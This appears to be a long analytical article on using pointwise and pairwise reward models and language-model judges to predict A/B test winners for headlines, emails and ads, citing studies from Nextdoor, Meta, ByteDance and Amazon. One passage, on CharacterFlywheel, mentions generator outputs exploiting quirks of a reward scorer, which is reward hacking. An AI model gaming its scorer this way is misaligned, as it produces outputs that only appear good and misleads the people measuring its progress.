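Scores against different references are not comparable, though, because adding any amount that depends only on M to both s(H; M) and s(L; M) leaves the probability unchanged. A firm that starts from ten drafts has to score all the alternatives against a common reference before merging them into one ranked list.

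A positive s(H; M), the score for replacing draft M with H, also doesn't mean that H will beat M. The natural benchmark is s(M; M), the score for leaving the draft alone. But the model is trained on sets of three different texts, where the replacement is never the same as the reference, so it would have to extrapolate to compute s(M; M).

### What a score gap leaves out

If a well-calibrated scorer gives one email 2.1 and another 1.8, the first has a 57% chance of winning a test against the second. The firm can infer little else from the scores, because adding 10 to all of them would leave every probability and training loss the same. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning. Lee and colleagues note under their results that only differences between scores are meaningful.

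The firm can't compare scores across contexts either. No training pair contains both a bookshop ad and a gym ad, so the loss also stays the same if every bookshop ad gains five points and every gym ad loses five. Comparing ads within a context cancels out the context's effect on clicks, so the scores contain no information about that effect. A bookshop ad that scores 2.1 could therefore have a higher or lower click rate than a gym ad that scores 1.4.

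The score gap also doesn't measure the size of the lift, though people can easily misread it that way. In the earlier example, the headlines have true click rates of 1.50% and 1.65%, and the better one wins 69% of small tests (3,500 impressions per headline) and over 99% of large ones (108,000 per headline). A scorer that matched these win rates exactly would put the two headlines 0.8 apart if it were trained on small tests and more than 4.6 apart if it were trained on large ones, even though the lift is 10% in both cases. A model fitted to click counts would put them about 0.1 apart regardless of traffic.

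A large score gap between two texts is hard to estimate. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* points out that the data needed to learn Bradley–Terry scores can grow exponentially with the largest score. At a gap of 5, the weaker text wins about one comparison in 150, and at a gap of 10, about one in 22,000, so a few hundred comparisons can hardly distinguish the two gaps. This shouldn't matter much when a firm is choosing among candidates with similar scores, but it is a reason not to trust the exact size of a very large lead.

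*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* casts doubt on whether a true numerical reward exists, beyond a ranking, when comparisons are the only evidence. That doubt is reasonable for opinions on chatbot answers, but in an A/B test each text has a true click rate in its own context, and the results table contains an estimate of it. An analyst who records only which text won discards that estimate.

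This matters when a firm has to decide whether to launch at all. The best of five candidates may be worse than the email already in use, and best-of-N returns it anyway. Scoring the current email alongside the five shows whether the model prefers the new one. But if the new email scores 0.3 higher, the firm still doesn't know whether to expect hundreds of extra clicks or thousands, so it can't weigh the gain against the cost of review or the risk of a mistake.

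A firm that has kept its click counts can put the lift back. Jung and An convert scores into click rates with

r = σ(α + β × s)

They fit one value of β to past experiments and set α for each experiment from its total clicks. Those clicks don't exist before a launch, but a firm could set α from the click rate of its current email. Suppose that rate is 1.0% and the new email leads by 0.3. The formula then predicts a click rate of 1.16% if β is 0.5, or about 1,600 extra clicks per million recipients, and 1.03% if β is 0.1, or about 300 extra clicks.

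A pointwise model that predicts click rates gives such a figure without the extra step, so Ye and colleagues could use predicted rates as the starting point for a live experiment. However, the prediction may be inaccurate if the campaign is unlike any in the training data. Nextdoor's pointwise model outputs the probability of the word "yes" rather than a click rate, so a line that scores 60% could still draw very few clicks.

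### Order effects and cycles in a comparator

A pairwise model's answer can change when the two texts swap places. Nextdoor's engineers shuffled the order of each pair in training so that position would not predict the winner, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will pick the same text in both orders.

Jung and An trained their comparator on each pair in both orders, and combined the results from both orders when using it. For example, if a comparator gives headline A a 60% chance of beating headline B when A comes first and a 45% chance when A comes second, the log-odds are 0.41 and −0.20. Their average is 0.10, which corresponds to a chance of about 53%. Correcting for order this way doubles the number of calls to the comparator.

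The effect of order can be very large in models not trained on clicks. When Jung and An asked Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 which headline in each of 2,292 Upworthy pairs had the higher click rate, it chose the same headline in both orders 72% of the time. A compressed version of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, did so on only 27% of pairs when they asked it which headline it would click as a reader. Random choice would give the same headline in both orders half the time, so the small model was mostly choosing a position. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), which runs tournaments between answers with a language model as the judge, also reports results with a correction for order.

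Comparators can also be inconsistent across pairs, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined such cycles in a language model's judgments of answers from three chat models at a time, and found a similar pattern whether or not it required a minimum margin to count a win. According to *ELSPR* (2025), even advanced judges such as GPT-4 show substantial inconsistency of this kind, and an earlier attempt to fix it with six different prompts achieved little. These judges evaluate chat answers, so a comparator trained on clicks could produce cycles at a quite different rate.

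A scorer can't produce a cycle, because three numbers always have an order. For click prediction this is no real restriction. Each text in an A/B test has its own click rate, and if A's rate is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. Any cycle among texts for the same audience must therefore contain at least one mistake. (Human evaluators who read two answers side by side are another matter, since they may truly prefer each of three answers to the next.)

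### Running the tournament

Because a comparator handles two texts at a time, the firm needs a rule for using its results to choose among many. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) shuffles the candidates, compares the first two, and then compares the winner so far with each remaining candidate in turn. This takes N − 1 comparisons for N candidates, the fewest needed to pick a single winner.

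With the cycle above, the outcome depends on the shuffle, because whichever text comes last wins. If the order is A, B, C, then A beats B and loses to C. If the order is B, C, A, then B beats C and loses to A.

A knockout bracket, in which winners meet winners, uses the same number of comparisons as the rule that keeps the current winner, and it handles errors a little better. If there are eight candidates and the best one has an independent 70% chance of winning each of its matches, it must win three matches to win the bracket, and the chance of that is 0.7³, or 34%. Under the rule that keeps the current winner, it must win between one and seven matches, depending on when it enters, and its average chance is about 28%.

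Comparing every pair takes more computation but tolerates errors better, because a mistake takes one point from a candidate instead of eliminating it. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that the candidate with the most wins is always acceptable if at least one candidate is acceptable and the comparator always picks an acceptable candidate over an unacceptable one. This holds even if the comparator's other choices are arbitrary.

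To prove this, let B be the number of unacceptable candidates. Every acceptable candidate beats all the unacceptable ones, so it has at least B wins. An unacceptable candidate can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. For example, with two acceptable subject lines and three unacceptable ones, each acceptable line wins at least three comparisons and each unacceptable line wins at most two.

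A knockout gives the same guarantee under the same condition, since only an acceptable candidate can eliminate another acceptable one. But the condition is hard to meet. The five subject lines contain six mixed pairs, and a comparator that is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only 38% of the time. Comparing every pair is useful in practice because it often recovers from some of those errors.

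*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also uses a model that accepts exactly two candidates, so it offers two methods for comparing more. It uses a knockout to find the best answer. To rate every answer, it compares all pairs, or only a sample of them to save computation, and applies Elo, the rating system from chess. It can also run each comparison several times and take a majority vote.

The number of calls grows quickly when every candidate meets every other:

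| Candidates | Scorer | Knockout | Every pair | Every pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 45 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 49 | 1,225 | 2,450 |

Zeng and colleagues write that their comparator ranks a list of m candidates in m − 1 calls. A knockout with that many calls can find a winner, but in general it doesn't order the other candidates. Fifty candidates have 50! possible orders, and one comparison can at best halve the number still possible, so guaranteeing a full ranking takes at least 215 comparisons, even if the comparator never errs. A knockout is therefore enough for Nextdoor, which sends one subject line per post, but it is a poor way to choose thirty emails out of fifty for a live test.

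The extra calls matter more when a firm has to choose often. For a large campaign, 2,450 short calls are a minor expense compared with a test on millions of recipients. Nextdoor chooses a subject line for every post it emails, and it limits the expense by storing the winner, so the models run once for a post that goes out about 600 times.

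## Why measured comparisons of pointwise and pairwise scoring disagree

Firms that have tried both designs disagree about which works better. At Nextdoor, Zeng and colleagues measured pair accuracy, the share of tested pairs in which a model ranks the winner of the live test higher. Their pointwise model reached 66.85%, and their pairwise comparator reached at most 64.98%. At Meta, Jiang and colleagues found that a pointwise model was worse at ordering similar ads than a scorer trained on pairs, but they published no numbers.

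Two papers from September 2026 also favour pairwise scoring. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the designs at ByteDance on advertising videos for TikTok, and got 52.92% from a pointwise model and 60.85% from a scorer trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, asked language models to play shoppers and predict the results of A/B tests. The models did better when they were shown both versions together than when they judged each one alone.

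The results conflict less than they seem to, because each firm compared different things:

| Firm | Pointwise side | Pairwise side | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor | Trained on "Yes" for each post's winning line and "No" for the loser | Comparator that reads both lines | Pointwise, by 1.9 points |
| Meta | Trained on raw click rates | Scorer trained on pairs | Pairwise, no figures |
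| ByteDance | Trained on click rates | Scorer trained on pairs | Pairwise, by 7.9 points |
| Amazon | Prompted model that sees one version | Prompted model that sees both | Pairwise, by 5 to 35 points |

Nextdoor's labels cancel out the effect of the post, which Meta's raw click rates still include. Amazon's models were never trained on test results, so their scores reflect what a language model had already learned about shoppers.

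### Raw click rates as a training target

A regression on raw click rates can fit them well from differences between campaigns, without learning which text within a campaign is better. Meta's data would have made this more likely, since Jiang and colleagues expect property and restaurant ads to have drastically different click rates.

ByteDance's experiment shows that careful randomisation within each product doesn't fix this. For each product, the system showed users one of 12 generated videos at random, bypassing the ranking software that would normally favour some of them. Bu and colleagues kept only videos with at least 1,000 impressions and paired the best and worst performers for each product. This makes comparisons between videos for the same product fair, but a regression across products still has to account for why some products get more clicks than others. The pointwise model's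 accuracy was 52.92%, barely better than chance.

Noisy labels probably lower both models' accuracies. If all 12 videos had a true click rate of 2% and received 1,000 impressions each, chance alone would typically put the best at about 2.7% and the worst at about 1.3%. Some of ByteDance's winners must therefore be no better than the losers. Because this noise affects both models, the gap between their accuracies is more informative than either figure.

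Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a theoretical account of when such a gap should appear. They assume, as in the algebra of the previous section, that a response is the sum of a context term and a text term. One method fits the responses directly, and the other fits the differences between responses in the same context. Their upper limits on the error in ranking texts have this form:

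pointwise error ≤ 2ε + terms that shrink as data accumulates

pairwise error ≤ terms that shrink as data accumulates

Here ε is the mean squared error of the best model the firm could fit, so more data doesn't reduce it. It is large when the model can't represent the context term, for example because the text of an ad doesn't reveal its audience. An upper limit alone doesn't prove that the pointwise method does badly, but the paper also constructs a case in which the pointwise method fails and the pairwise method succeeds.

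Taking differences discards information, though. Suppose a firm has run 1,000 tests with two headlines each and wants to know whether questions get more clicks. In 100 tests, one headline is a question and the other isn't. In 450 tests both are questions, and in the other 450 neither is. A pairwise method can use only the 100 mixed tests to estimate the effect of questions. A pointwise regression uses all 2,000 headlines, and the standard error of its estimate is about a third as large, provided that the tests don't differ in topic or audience.

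Lee, Kim and colleagues find that neither method is always better for linear models, because the pairwise method removes the bias that context causes but its estimates can vary more from one dataset to another. A newsletter that goes to the same list every week might be better off with raw rates. Meta's advertisers and Upworthy's daily mix of visitors are much less uniform, so bias is likely to be a bigger problem there than the extra variation in the estimates.

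### What Nextdoor's 66.85% is worth

Always choosing the post's opening words would be right in 60% of Nextdoor's training pairs, so random guessing is the wrong benchmark for its models.

The published results make it possible to estimate the balance of the test set too. When Nextdoor's reward model chose ChatGPT's line, it was right 67% of the time, and it found 37% of the pairs that ChatGPT's line had won. If those figures describe the model with 66.85% accuracy, ChatGPT's line won about 41% of the test pairs. In 1,000 pairs:

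- Always choosing the opening words gets about 592 right.
- The model departs from that rule in about 225 pairs, and is right in 151 of them and wrong in 74.
- Its total is therefore 592 + 151 − 74 = 669.

So the pointwise model gains just under 8 percentage points over a rule that needs no model, and the comparator gains just under 6.

A model could learn the rule itself from the style of the lines. Both of Nextdoor's models take the whole post as input along with the subject lines, so they can detect whether a line repeats the post's opening words and favour it. After one pass through the training data, the pointwise model scored 59.77%, about what it would score by always favouring such lines. In a separate experiment, the engineers trained a generator on the preferred lines, and about 61% of its test outputs were exact copies of the rule-based line, which suggests that the pattern is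 strong.

The published examples suggest what else the reward model learned. It correctly preferred "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" to "Good morning neighbors.", and a headline about a shooting suspect to a bare web address. It did worse on lines that were nearly the same. "Please keep your cars locked at all times." won its test, but the model preferred ChatGPT's version, which dropped "Please". In another error, both lines read "Mike's Carwash scratched my car", so no model could have predicted the winner from the words.

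Keeping the opening unless it is a greeting or a link may be a good policy for Nextdoor, but it would not help much in choosing among several lines written by ChatGPT.

The two designs also differ less at Nextdoor than their names suggest. The rule-based line comes from the start of the post, and the prompt includes the post, so the pointwise model has the competing line in its input when it scores ChatGPT's line.

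### A small gap that depends on training time

The order of Nextdoor's two models changed during training:

| Passes through the training data | Pointwise model | Pairwise comparator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.77% | 61.71% |
| 2 | 61.40% | 64.98% |
| 3 | 65.06% | 64.59% |
| 4 | 66.85% | 64.82% |

After two training passes, the pairwise comparator led the pointwise model by 3.6 points, so an engineer with a budget for only two passes would have concluded that the comparator was better. The pointwise model finished ahead by a smaller margin, but it was still improving when training stopped, so its lead might have grown.

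Zeng and colleagues don't give the size of their test set, so it is hard to tell whether the 1.9-point gap is due to chance. If the two models disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 test pairs, which would make the result unremarkable, and 0.7 points with 5,000, which would make it fairly convincing. They report that the pointwise model was generally ahead across different post lengths, numbers of clicks and degrees of similarity between the lines, which is some evidence that the gap is not due to chance.

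The comparator may also have had an avoidable handicap, since the engineers don't describe averaging its answers over both orders at test time.

Nextdoor didn't test the design that Meta chose, a pairwise-trained scorer. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compared that design with classifiers that label winners and losers separately, much as Nextdoor's pointwise model does. The paper used answers from chat models, with a large existing reward model in place of human judges. Each trained model then picked the best of 500 answers to a prompt, and the large reward model scored its choices.

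Over more than 12,000 training runs, the classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry scorers, but the Bradley–Terry scorers did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The error rates in that experiment ranged from 5% to 38%.

Nextdoor's labels almost certainly contain more than 10% errors. If each of two subject lines goes to 300 people, a line with a true click rate of 6% will lose to one with a rate of 5% in about three out of ten tests. Sun and colleagues' results therefore suggest that training on separate "Yes" and "No" labels was a sensible choice for Nextdoor. But they trained small models on fixed numerical summaries of each answer, and their results may not carry over to language models trained in full.

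Their reward models also improved when the training pairs contained answers to different prompts, especially when the answers to any one prompt were much alike. Answers to different prompts tend to be further apart in quality, so the judge mislabels fewer of these pairs. This works because the judge grades every answer on one scale that already allows for the prompt. Click rates from different tests have no such common scale, so the finding doesn't justify pairing texts across tests.

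### Language models as untrained judges

Amazon's study covered 40 tests of visual designs on a shopping site, half of them measured by clicks and half by subscriptions. Benomar and colleagues built 935 simulated shoppers from anonymised shopping records. A language model played each of them and either said whether it would respond to a version or rated it from 1 to 10. The version with the higher average was the predicted winner. The table gives the share of the 40 tests that each of three Claude models from Anthropic predicted correctly:

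| Model | Yes or no, separately | Yes or no, together | Rating, separately | Rating, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 62% | 43% | 78% |
| Opus 4.5 | 55% | 75% | 50% | 60% |

Showing the model both versions together gave higher accuracy in all six comparisons. But each accuracy figure has a standard error of 7 or 8 points, and Haiku's five-point gain on ratings is a difference of two tests. Even when Sonnet saw both versions, it got only 9 of the 20 click tests right with yes-or-no answers, compared with 15 with ratings. The benchmark also left out tests with unclear results, so it is easier than a typical firm's backlog.

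Benomar and colleagues think a model struggles to place its scores on a consistent scale when it has nothing to compare an answer with. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that may help explain why. They gave four language models pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The models gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored each one alone, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they saw the two together.

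Those answers were equal, so a tie was correct. Two designs in an A/B test almost never have exactly the same click rate, so a judge that scores them alike is no help in ranking them, even if the difference is small. A judge's readiness to find a difference leads to errors when answers are equal, but it may have helped Amazon's simulated shoppers.

Comparing answers side by side can also make a judge respond to irrelevant differences, such as style. In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took an answer that a judge had rejected and asked another model to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. The judge then chose again. Side-by-side judgments flipped in about 35% of cases, and separate scores in about 9%. Larger judges were not reliably better. Side-by-side judgments flipped in 38% of cases for one model with 70 billion parameters and 33% for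 a related model with 3 billion. Separate scores may be more stable partly because they are coarse, since a judge that barely distinguishes two answers is less likely to reverse its choice.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found the same bias toward long answers and authoritative tones. As a remedy, they had the judge reason about each text separately before comparing them. This reduced the bias on a benchmark of deliberately misleading answers, and it did better than purely separate judging on an ordinary benchmark.

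Before training anything, Nextdoor's engineers showed GPT-3.5 two subject lines, one written by ChatGPT and one in the neighbour's own words, and asked which was more engaging. The prompt described an excellent line as "coherent, informative, and engaging". GPT-3.5 agreed with real users only 42.5% of the time. A judge that chose ChatGPT's line nine times in ten, regardless of content, would score about the same. Users preferred the neighbour's own words, while GPT-3.5 probably chose the tidier sentence.

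These judge studies are weaker evidence against a comparator trained on clicks. An assertive tone doesn't make an answer about tax more correct, but it can affect whether readers click on a subject line, and a comparator can learn the size of that effect from past tests. None of the studies tested a model trained on live outcomes, so they don't show how much of the bias would remain after such training.

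### Conditions that favour each design

A pointwise model trained on raw click rates suits a firm whose audience and format hardly change, or one that needs to forecast the click rate. If campaigns differ widely, the firm should subtract each campaign's average click rate or train on which text won each test. Either way, it can still use a model that reads one text at a time. When the winner labels are noisy, training the model to classify each text separately as a winner or not is a reasonable first choice. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes more attractive as tests grow large enough to make the labels reliable.

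A comparator is most promising when there are only a few candidates and they differ in small details, such as an emoji or a "Please". The firm should run each pair in both orders. If the training pairs always compare one source with another, it should also check the model against a rule that always chooses the more successful source. If a firm has no test results to train on, prompting a model with both versions looks better than asking for separate ratings. However, Amazon's 40 tests are limited evidence for this, and Nextdoor's 42.5% result shows that prompting can do worse than guessing.

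Scoring each candidate separately is more practical than comparing pairs when there are many candidates, especially if the firm also wants to train its generator. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on judging generated images, notes that a comparator whose answer depends on the order of two images would give the generator contradictory feedback about them. It therefore uses pairs to train the reward model and single scores to train the generator. *RewardAnything* (2025) also avoids the growing number of pairwise comparisons, by using a model that reads all the candidates at once and ranks them in one call.

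A firm can also use pointwise and pairwise models together. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on making chat models more engaging, uses a pointwise scorer to train the generator, then measures progress with that scorer and a separate pairwise comparator. An output that exploits a quirk of the scorer must still beat a competing output when the comparator compares the two. This protects only partly against such exploits, because both models learn from the same preference data and can share its mistakes.

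## How often a score picks the live winner

Jung and An report two accuracies for the same 8-billion-parameter model, which learned from Upworthy's click counts. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scored the live winner higher, was 87.4%. Its top-1 accuracy, the share of whole tests in which the text with the highest score also had the highest CTR, was only 47.0%. Published results use one measure or the other, often on very different data, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

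### What the percentages depend on

Guessing gives a pair accuracy of 50% no matter how many variants a test has, but its top-1 accuracy falls from 50% with two headlines to 17% with six. In Jung and An's tests, which had 4.28 headlines on average, guessing would find the best one 25.1% of the time. Good models also lose top-1 accuracy as headlines are added. If a model ranks the best headline above any given rival 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it puts that headline first in 51% of tests with four headlines and 33% of tests with six.

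Both measures also depend on how far apart the variants are. Jung and An's pairs are fairly easy, because each is the most clearly separated pair from its test, whereas the 47.0% also covers tests in which the leading headlines were nearly tied. Even among Jung and An's pairs, a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right on 79.8% of the third with the smallest gaps in click rate and 87.1% of the third with the largest.

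How inconsistent answers are scored can matter just as much. On 28% of Jung and An's headline pairs, Sonnet 5.5 chose a different headline when the order was reversed. Its accuracy is 68.0% if those pairs get half credit and 54.0% if they get none.

### Guessing Upworthy's best headline

Ye and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy on 3,263 Upworthy tests they had kept out of training. Their 2024 paper appeared in a marketing journal in 2025. In the table below, an embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text.

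| Method | Tests in which it found the best headline |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.0% |
| GPT-4, asked for the catchiest headline | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, shown two solved examples first | 40.0% |
| OpenAI embeddings with linear regression | 46.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned on click rates | 46.9% |

The figure for random choice looks too high. By the paper's counts, half of the tests had four headlines and only 14% had fewer, so a random guess should succeed about 25% of the time, as it does in Jung and An's data. Measured from 25%, the fine-tuned model gains 22 percentage points instead of 14, which is more than the marginal improvement Ye and colleagues describe. But the model still misses the recorded winner more than half the time, which supports their view that it can't replace experiments.

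Solved examples helped GPT-4 only a little, and it did almost as well (38.8%) when the two examples had wrong answers. It probably learned more from them about the format of the task than about Upworthy's readers. The embedding method also improved slowly with more training data, from 44% to 46% when the share of the archive used for training rose from 20% to 70%.

People picked the winning headline no more often than they would have by guessing. In two surveys, Ye and colleagues showed university students pairs of headlines with significantly different click rates and asked which headline they found more attractive. The students chose the one with more clicks 45.2% of the time in one survey and 51.6% in the other, and regular news readers did no better. Because the surveys asked about the students' own taste, they don't test how well the students could have predicted other people's clicks.

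Professionals have also struggled to predict results. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing to pick the winners of 50 web page tests. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. They agreed with one another far more than with the results, so they seem to share ideas about good design that these tests didn't support. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells software for predicting such tests and so benefits if human judgment looks poor. But practitioners also did poorly in an independent quiz. More than 200 of them predicted the results of eight real tests for Ron Kohavi, an authority on online experiments, and averaged 2.3 correct answers.

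### Asking a model and training it on clicks

Ye and colleagues' prompted models are now old, and newer ones do better. They still trail models trained on clicks, even very small ones. Jung and An tested both kinds on the same 2,892 Upworthy pairs:

| Model | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown ten similar pairs with their results | 71.2% |
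| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got the higher CTR | 72.1% |
| Sentence embeddings with logistic regression | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on click counts | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained as a pairwise comparator | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click shares, reading up to eight headlines at once | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click counts, reading one headline at a time | 87.4% |

More elaborate prompting gained little. With long reasoning and five votes per pair, Opus 5.5 reached 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs, level with the embedding method. Adding training data made a bigger difference. The model that processes several headlines at once scored 77.8% with a quarter of the training data, 84.5% with half and 86.5% with all of it.

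The bottom two rows also compare pointwise and pairwise scoring. Both models learned from nearly the same information, and the pointwise model, which read each headline alone, was 0.9 points ahead (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 2.0). Seeing the rival headlines therefore gave no detectable advantage on these pairs.

Question marks explain some of the gap between prompted models and trained ones. On Upworthy, headlines with a question mark tended to lose to those without. Untrained Qwen3-8B favored headlines with question marks, while Opus 5.5 favored those without, but less than half as strongly as readers did. After training on clicks, the 8B model's preference closely matched readers'. The wording of the prompt also matters. Sonnet 5.5 and two smaller models were less accurate when Jung and An asked them which headline they would click than when asked which had the higher CTR.

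Memorization could have inflated the results, since Upworthy's winning headlines were on its public website for years. But when Jung and An gave the 8B model the first half of each of 600 headlines, it completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no better than losers. They didn't run this check on Opus 5.5, but remembering the winners would only have helped it, so memorization can't explain why it did worse.

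All of these pairs come from one publisher between 2013 and 2015, and training on past behaviour doesn't help equally in every setting. In a log of news recommendations, Sonnet 5.5 and a trained 8B model were both given each reader's earlier clicks. Sonnet 5.5 picked the article the reader clicked next in 38.6% of 3,000 lists and the trained model did so in 38.1%, compared with about 22% for guessing. A trained model given only the captions of short videos got 56.2% of pairs right on viewing time. Captions may contain too little information about a video to predict whether someone will keep watching it.

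### Simulated readers

A firm without test results can ask a language model to play several kinds of reader and average their answers. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, compared this with asking about a reader in general. Each headline got 30 scores for how likely a click was, either three from each of ten demographic personas or all 30 from a generic reader. The table shows top-1 accuracy on 188 Upworthy tests:

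| Model | Ten personas | Generic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

GPT-4.1's score of 61.7% doesn't show that it is better than the fine-tuned Llama, which scored 46.9%, because Maiorano kept only the 190 of 1,695 tests in which the winner was significantly ahead of every rival. An earlier comparison using Gemini, with a looser rule that admitted 399 tests, got 49.2% for the generic reader and 34.6% for the personas.

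Selection can't explain the difference between the two methods, because both scored the same headlines. The generic reader also stayed ahead, by 11 points with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4.1, after Maiorano removed the months in which Upworthy's randomisation was faulty. The experiment doesn't show why the personas did worse. On Reddit, the personas did better, picking the title with the highest share of upvotes in 40.3% of cases, compared with 30.2% for the generic reader, but those posts appeared at different times and without random assignment. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate audiences, though the Upworthy result doesn't favour personas.

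Personas based on real clicks may be more useful. Jung and An had Sonnet 5.5 write eight reader profiles from past winners and losers, then used 800 training pairs to weight the profiles' answers. This method got 71.0% of 600 pairs right, about the same as the 70.2% that Opus 5.5 got from a plain question, which takes much less work.

### The noise ceiling

Jiang and colleagues report that Meta's scorer for AdLlama picked the live winner in about 57% of pairs of ads outside its training data. Meta's pairs didn't have to show a significant difference, so many of the labels must be wrong, and the result isn't directly comparable with 87.4%. A model that correctly prefers the better text is marked wrong whenever the live test happened to favour the worse one.

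Let q be the probability that the label is right and a the probability that the model picks the truly better text. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

m = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

An earlier calculation put q at about 71% for two ads with a 10% lift between them and Meta's minimum traffic. If q is 0.70, even a perfect model (a = 1) measures only 70%. Solving for a gives

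a = (m − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

and for Meta's scorer

a = (0.57 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 0.675

So a measured 57% would mean that the model picks the better text 67.5% of the time. The answer depends heavily on q:

| Share of labels that are right (and the highest score a model can get) | True accuracy implied by a measured 57% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 85% |
| 70% | 67.5% |
| 80% | 61.7% |
| 90% | 58.8% |
| 100% | 57% |

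The formula assumes that the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors, which is unlikely to be quite true. When one text is much better than the other, the live test and the model are both more likely to pick the better one. Suppose that half the pairs are hard, with q = 0.55 and a = 0.55, and the other half are easy, with q = 0.85 and a = 0.75. The average label accuracy is 70% and the model's true accuracy is 65%. Its measured accuracy is 59%, which the formula would convert to a true accuracy of 72.5%. The 67.5% for Meta's scorer may therefore be too high, even if the guess about the labels is correct.

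A model can also learn the errors in its labels. If Meta's delivery system regularly shows one style of ad to more interested readers, a model trained on the results will predict that style to win. Those predictions will count as correct when they match labels that are wrong for the same reason.

Top-1 accuracy has a ceiling too, because the best headline doesn't always get the highest observed click rate. In a hypothetical test of four headlines with true click rates of 1.3%, 1.4%, 1.5% and 1.6%, and 3,500 impressions each, the best one has only about a 51% chance of finishing first, so a model that always identified it would score about 51%. Many of Upworthy's headlines differed by more than this, so the ceiling there is probably higher. Still, in some of the tests that Ye and colleagues' models got "wrong", the best headline must have lost by chance.

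### Abstaining on uncertain cases

If a model's confidence indicates which of its predictions are likely to be right, a firm can use those and run live tests for the rest. Dooskin tried this with 330 tests of web pages from a marketing agency's catalogue. For each test, Gemini 3 Flash was given screenshots of the old and new versions and made 16 to 20 predictions about which had won.

The new version had won about 76% of the time, so always choosing it would look like an accurate method. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

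κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the model and the results favour each version. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Gemini's κ was 0.141 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.248). If the old and new versions had each won half the tests and the model had picked each equally often, this κ would correspond to a pair accuracy of 57%.

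Even this may be too high. In 44% of the tests, the difference between the versions wasn't significant, but the agency named a winner anyway. On significant results alone, κ fell to 0.108, with an interval that included zero. Random label errors should instead have made agreement worse on the tests without a significant difference. Dooskin suspects that the agency's staff and the model share the same beliefs about good design, which would break the independence assumption behind the noise ceiling. The two κ values are too close to show whether this is true.

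Dooskin abstained on tests in which the votes were close. The margin had to be at least 60% of all votes, so a 13–3 result counted and a 12–4 result didn't. This left 49% of the tests, and κ on the significant ones rose to 0.311. But the interval was wide, from 0.025 to 0.555, and 60% was one of several thresholds Dooskin tried.

A follow-up on 109 other tests, this time requiring a unanimous vote, went badly. The model made 33 predictions and got 25 right, or 75.8%. The new version had won 31 of those 33 tests, so always choosing it would have been right 93.9% of the time. Chance agreement was 78.0%, which gives

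κ = (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.10

Dooskin had calculated beforehand that a reliable answer would take about 140 unanimous predictions, so this result neither confirms nor rules out the earlier one. It does show that a model can be confident and right three times out of four, yet still be useless. The model also tends to repeat itself, so 16 votes were only about as informative as two independent ones. On 31 tests that also had a unanimous vote in an earlier run, it made the same choice in both runs.

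The same idea is simpler to apply to headlines. Sonnet 5.5 picked the same headline in both orders for 72% of Jung and An's pairs, and it was right on 75.0% of those. With a scorer trained on pairs, the firm could use the gap between two scores instead. If the scorer is well calibrated, a gap of at least 0.41 means the higher-scoring headline has at least a 60% chance of winning a test like those in the training data. The threshold should come from live results that the model hasn't seen, since Dooskin's experience shows that consistent answers can still be wrong.

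### Sorting ads is a different task

In September 2026 Vidmob, a company that analyses advertisements, reported that its model was 81% accurate at sorting ads from the American supermarket chain Kroger into those with high and low conversion rates, where a conversion is an online purchase. *Half of Kroger's Meta and DV360 spend went to low-converting ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the study covered 1,934 video and image ads on Meta and a Google advertising platform. Vidmob trained the model on results from 2025 and tested it on ads from the first three months of 2026.

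MMA's *How to Scale Creative Intelligence*, a notice from the trade body that worked on the study, describes this as predicting conversion performance 81% of the time. The ads in the study promoted different things at different times, so a model can sort them well by recognising a popular offer. A model that relied on this would still have to guess which version of any one ad was best, as would a regression that had learned only campaign averages. The 81% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model would pick the winner of an A/B test.

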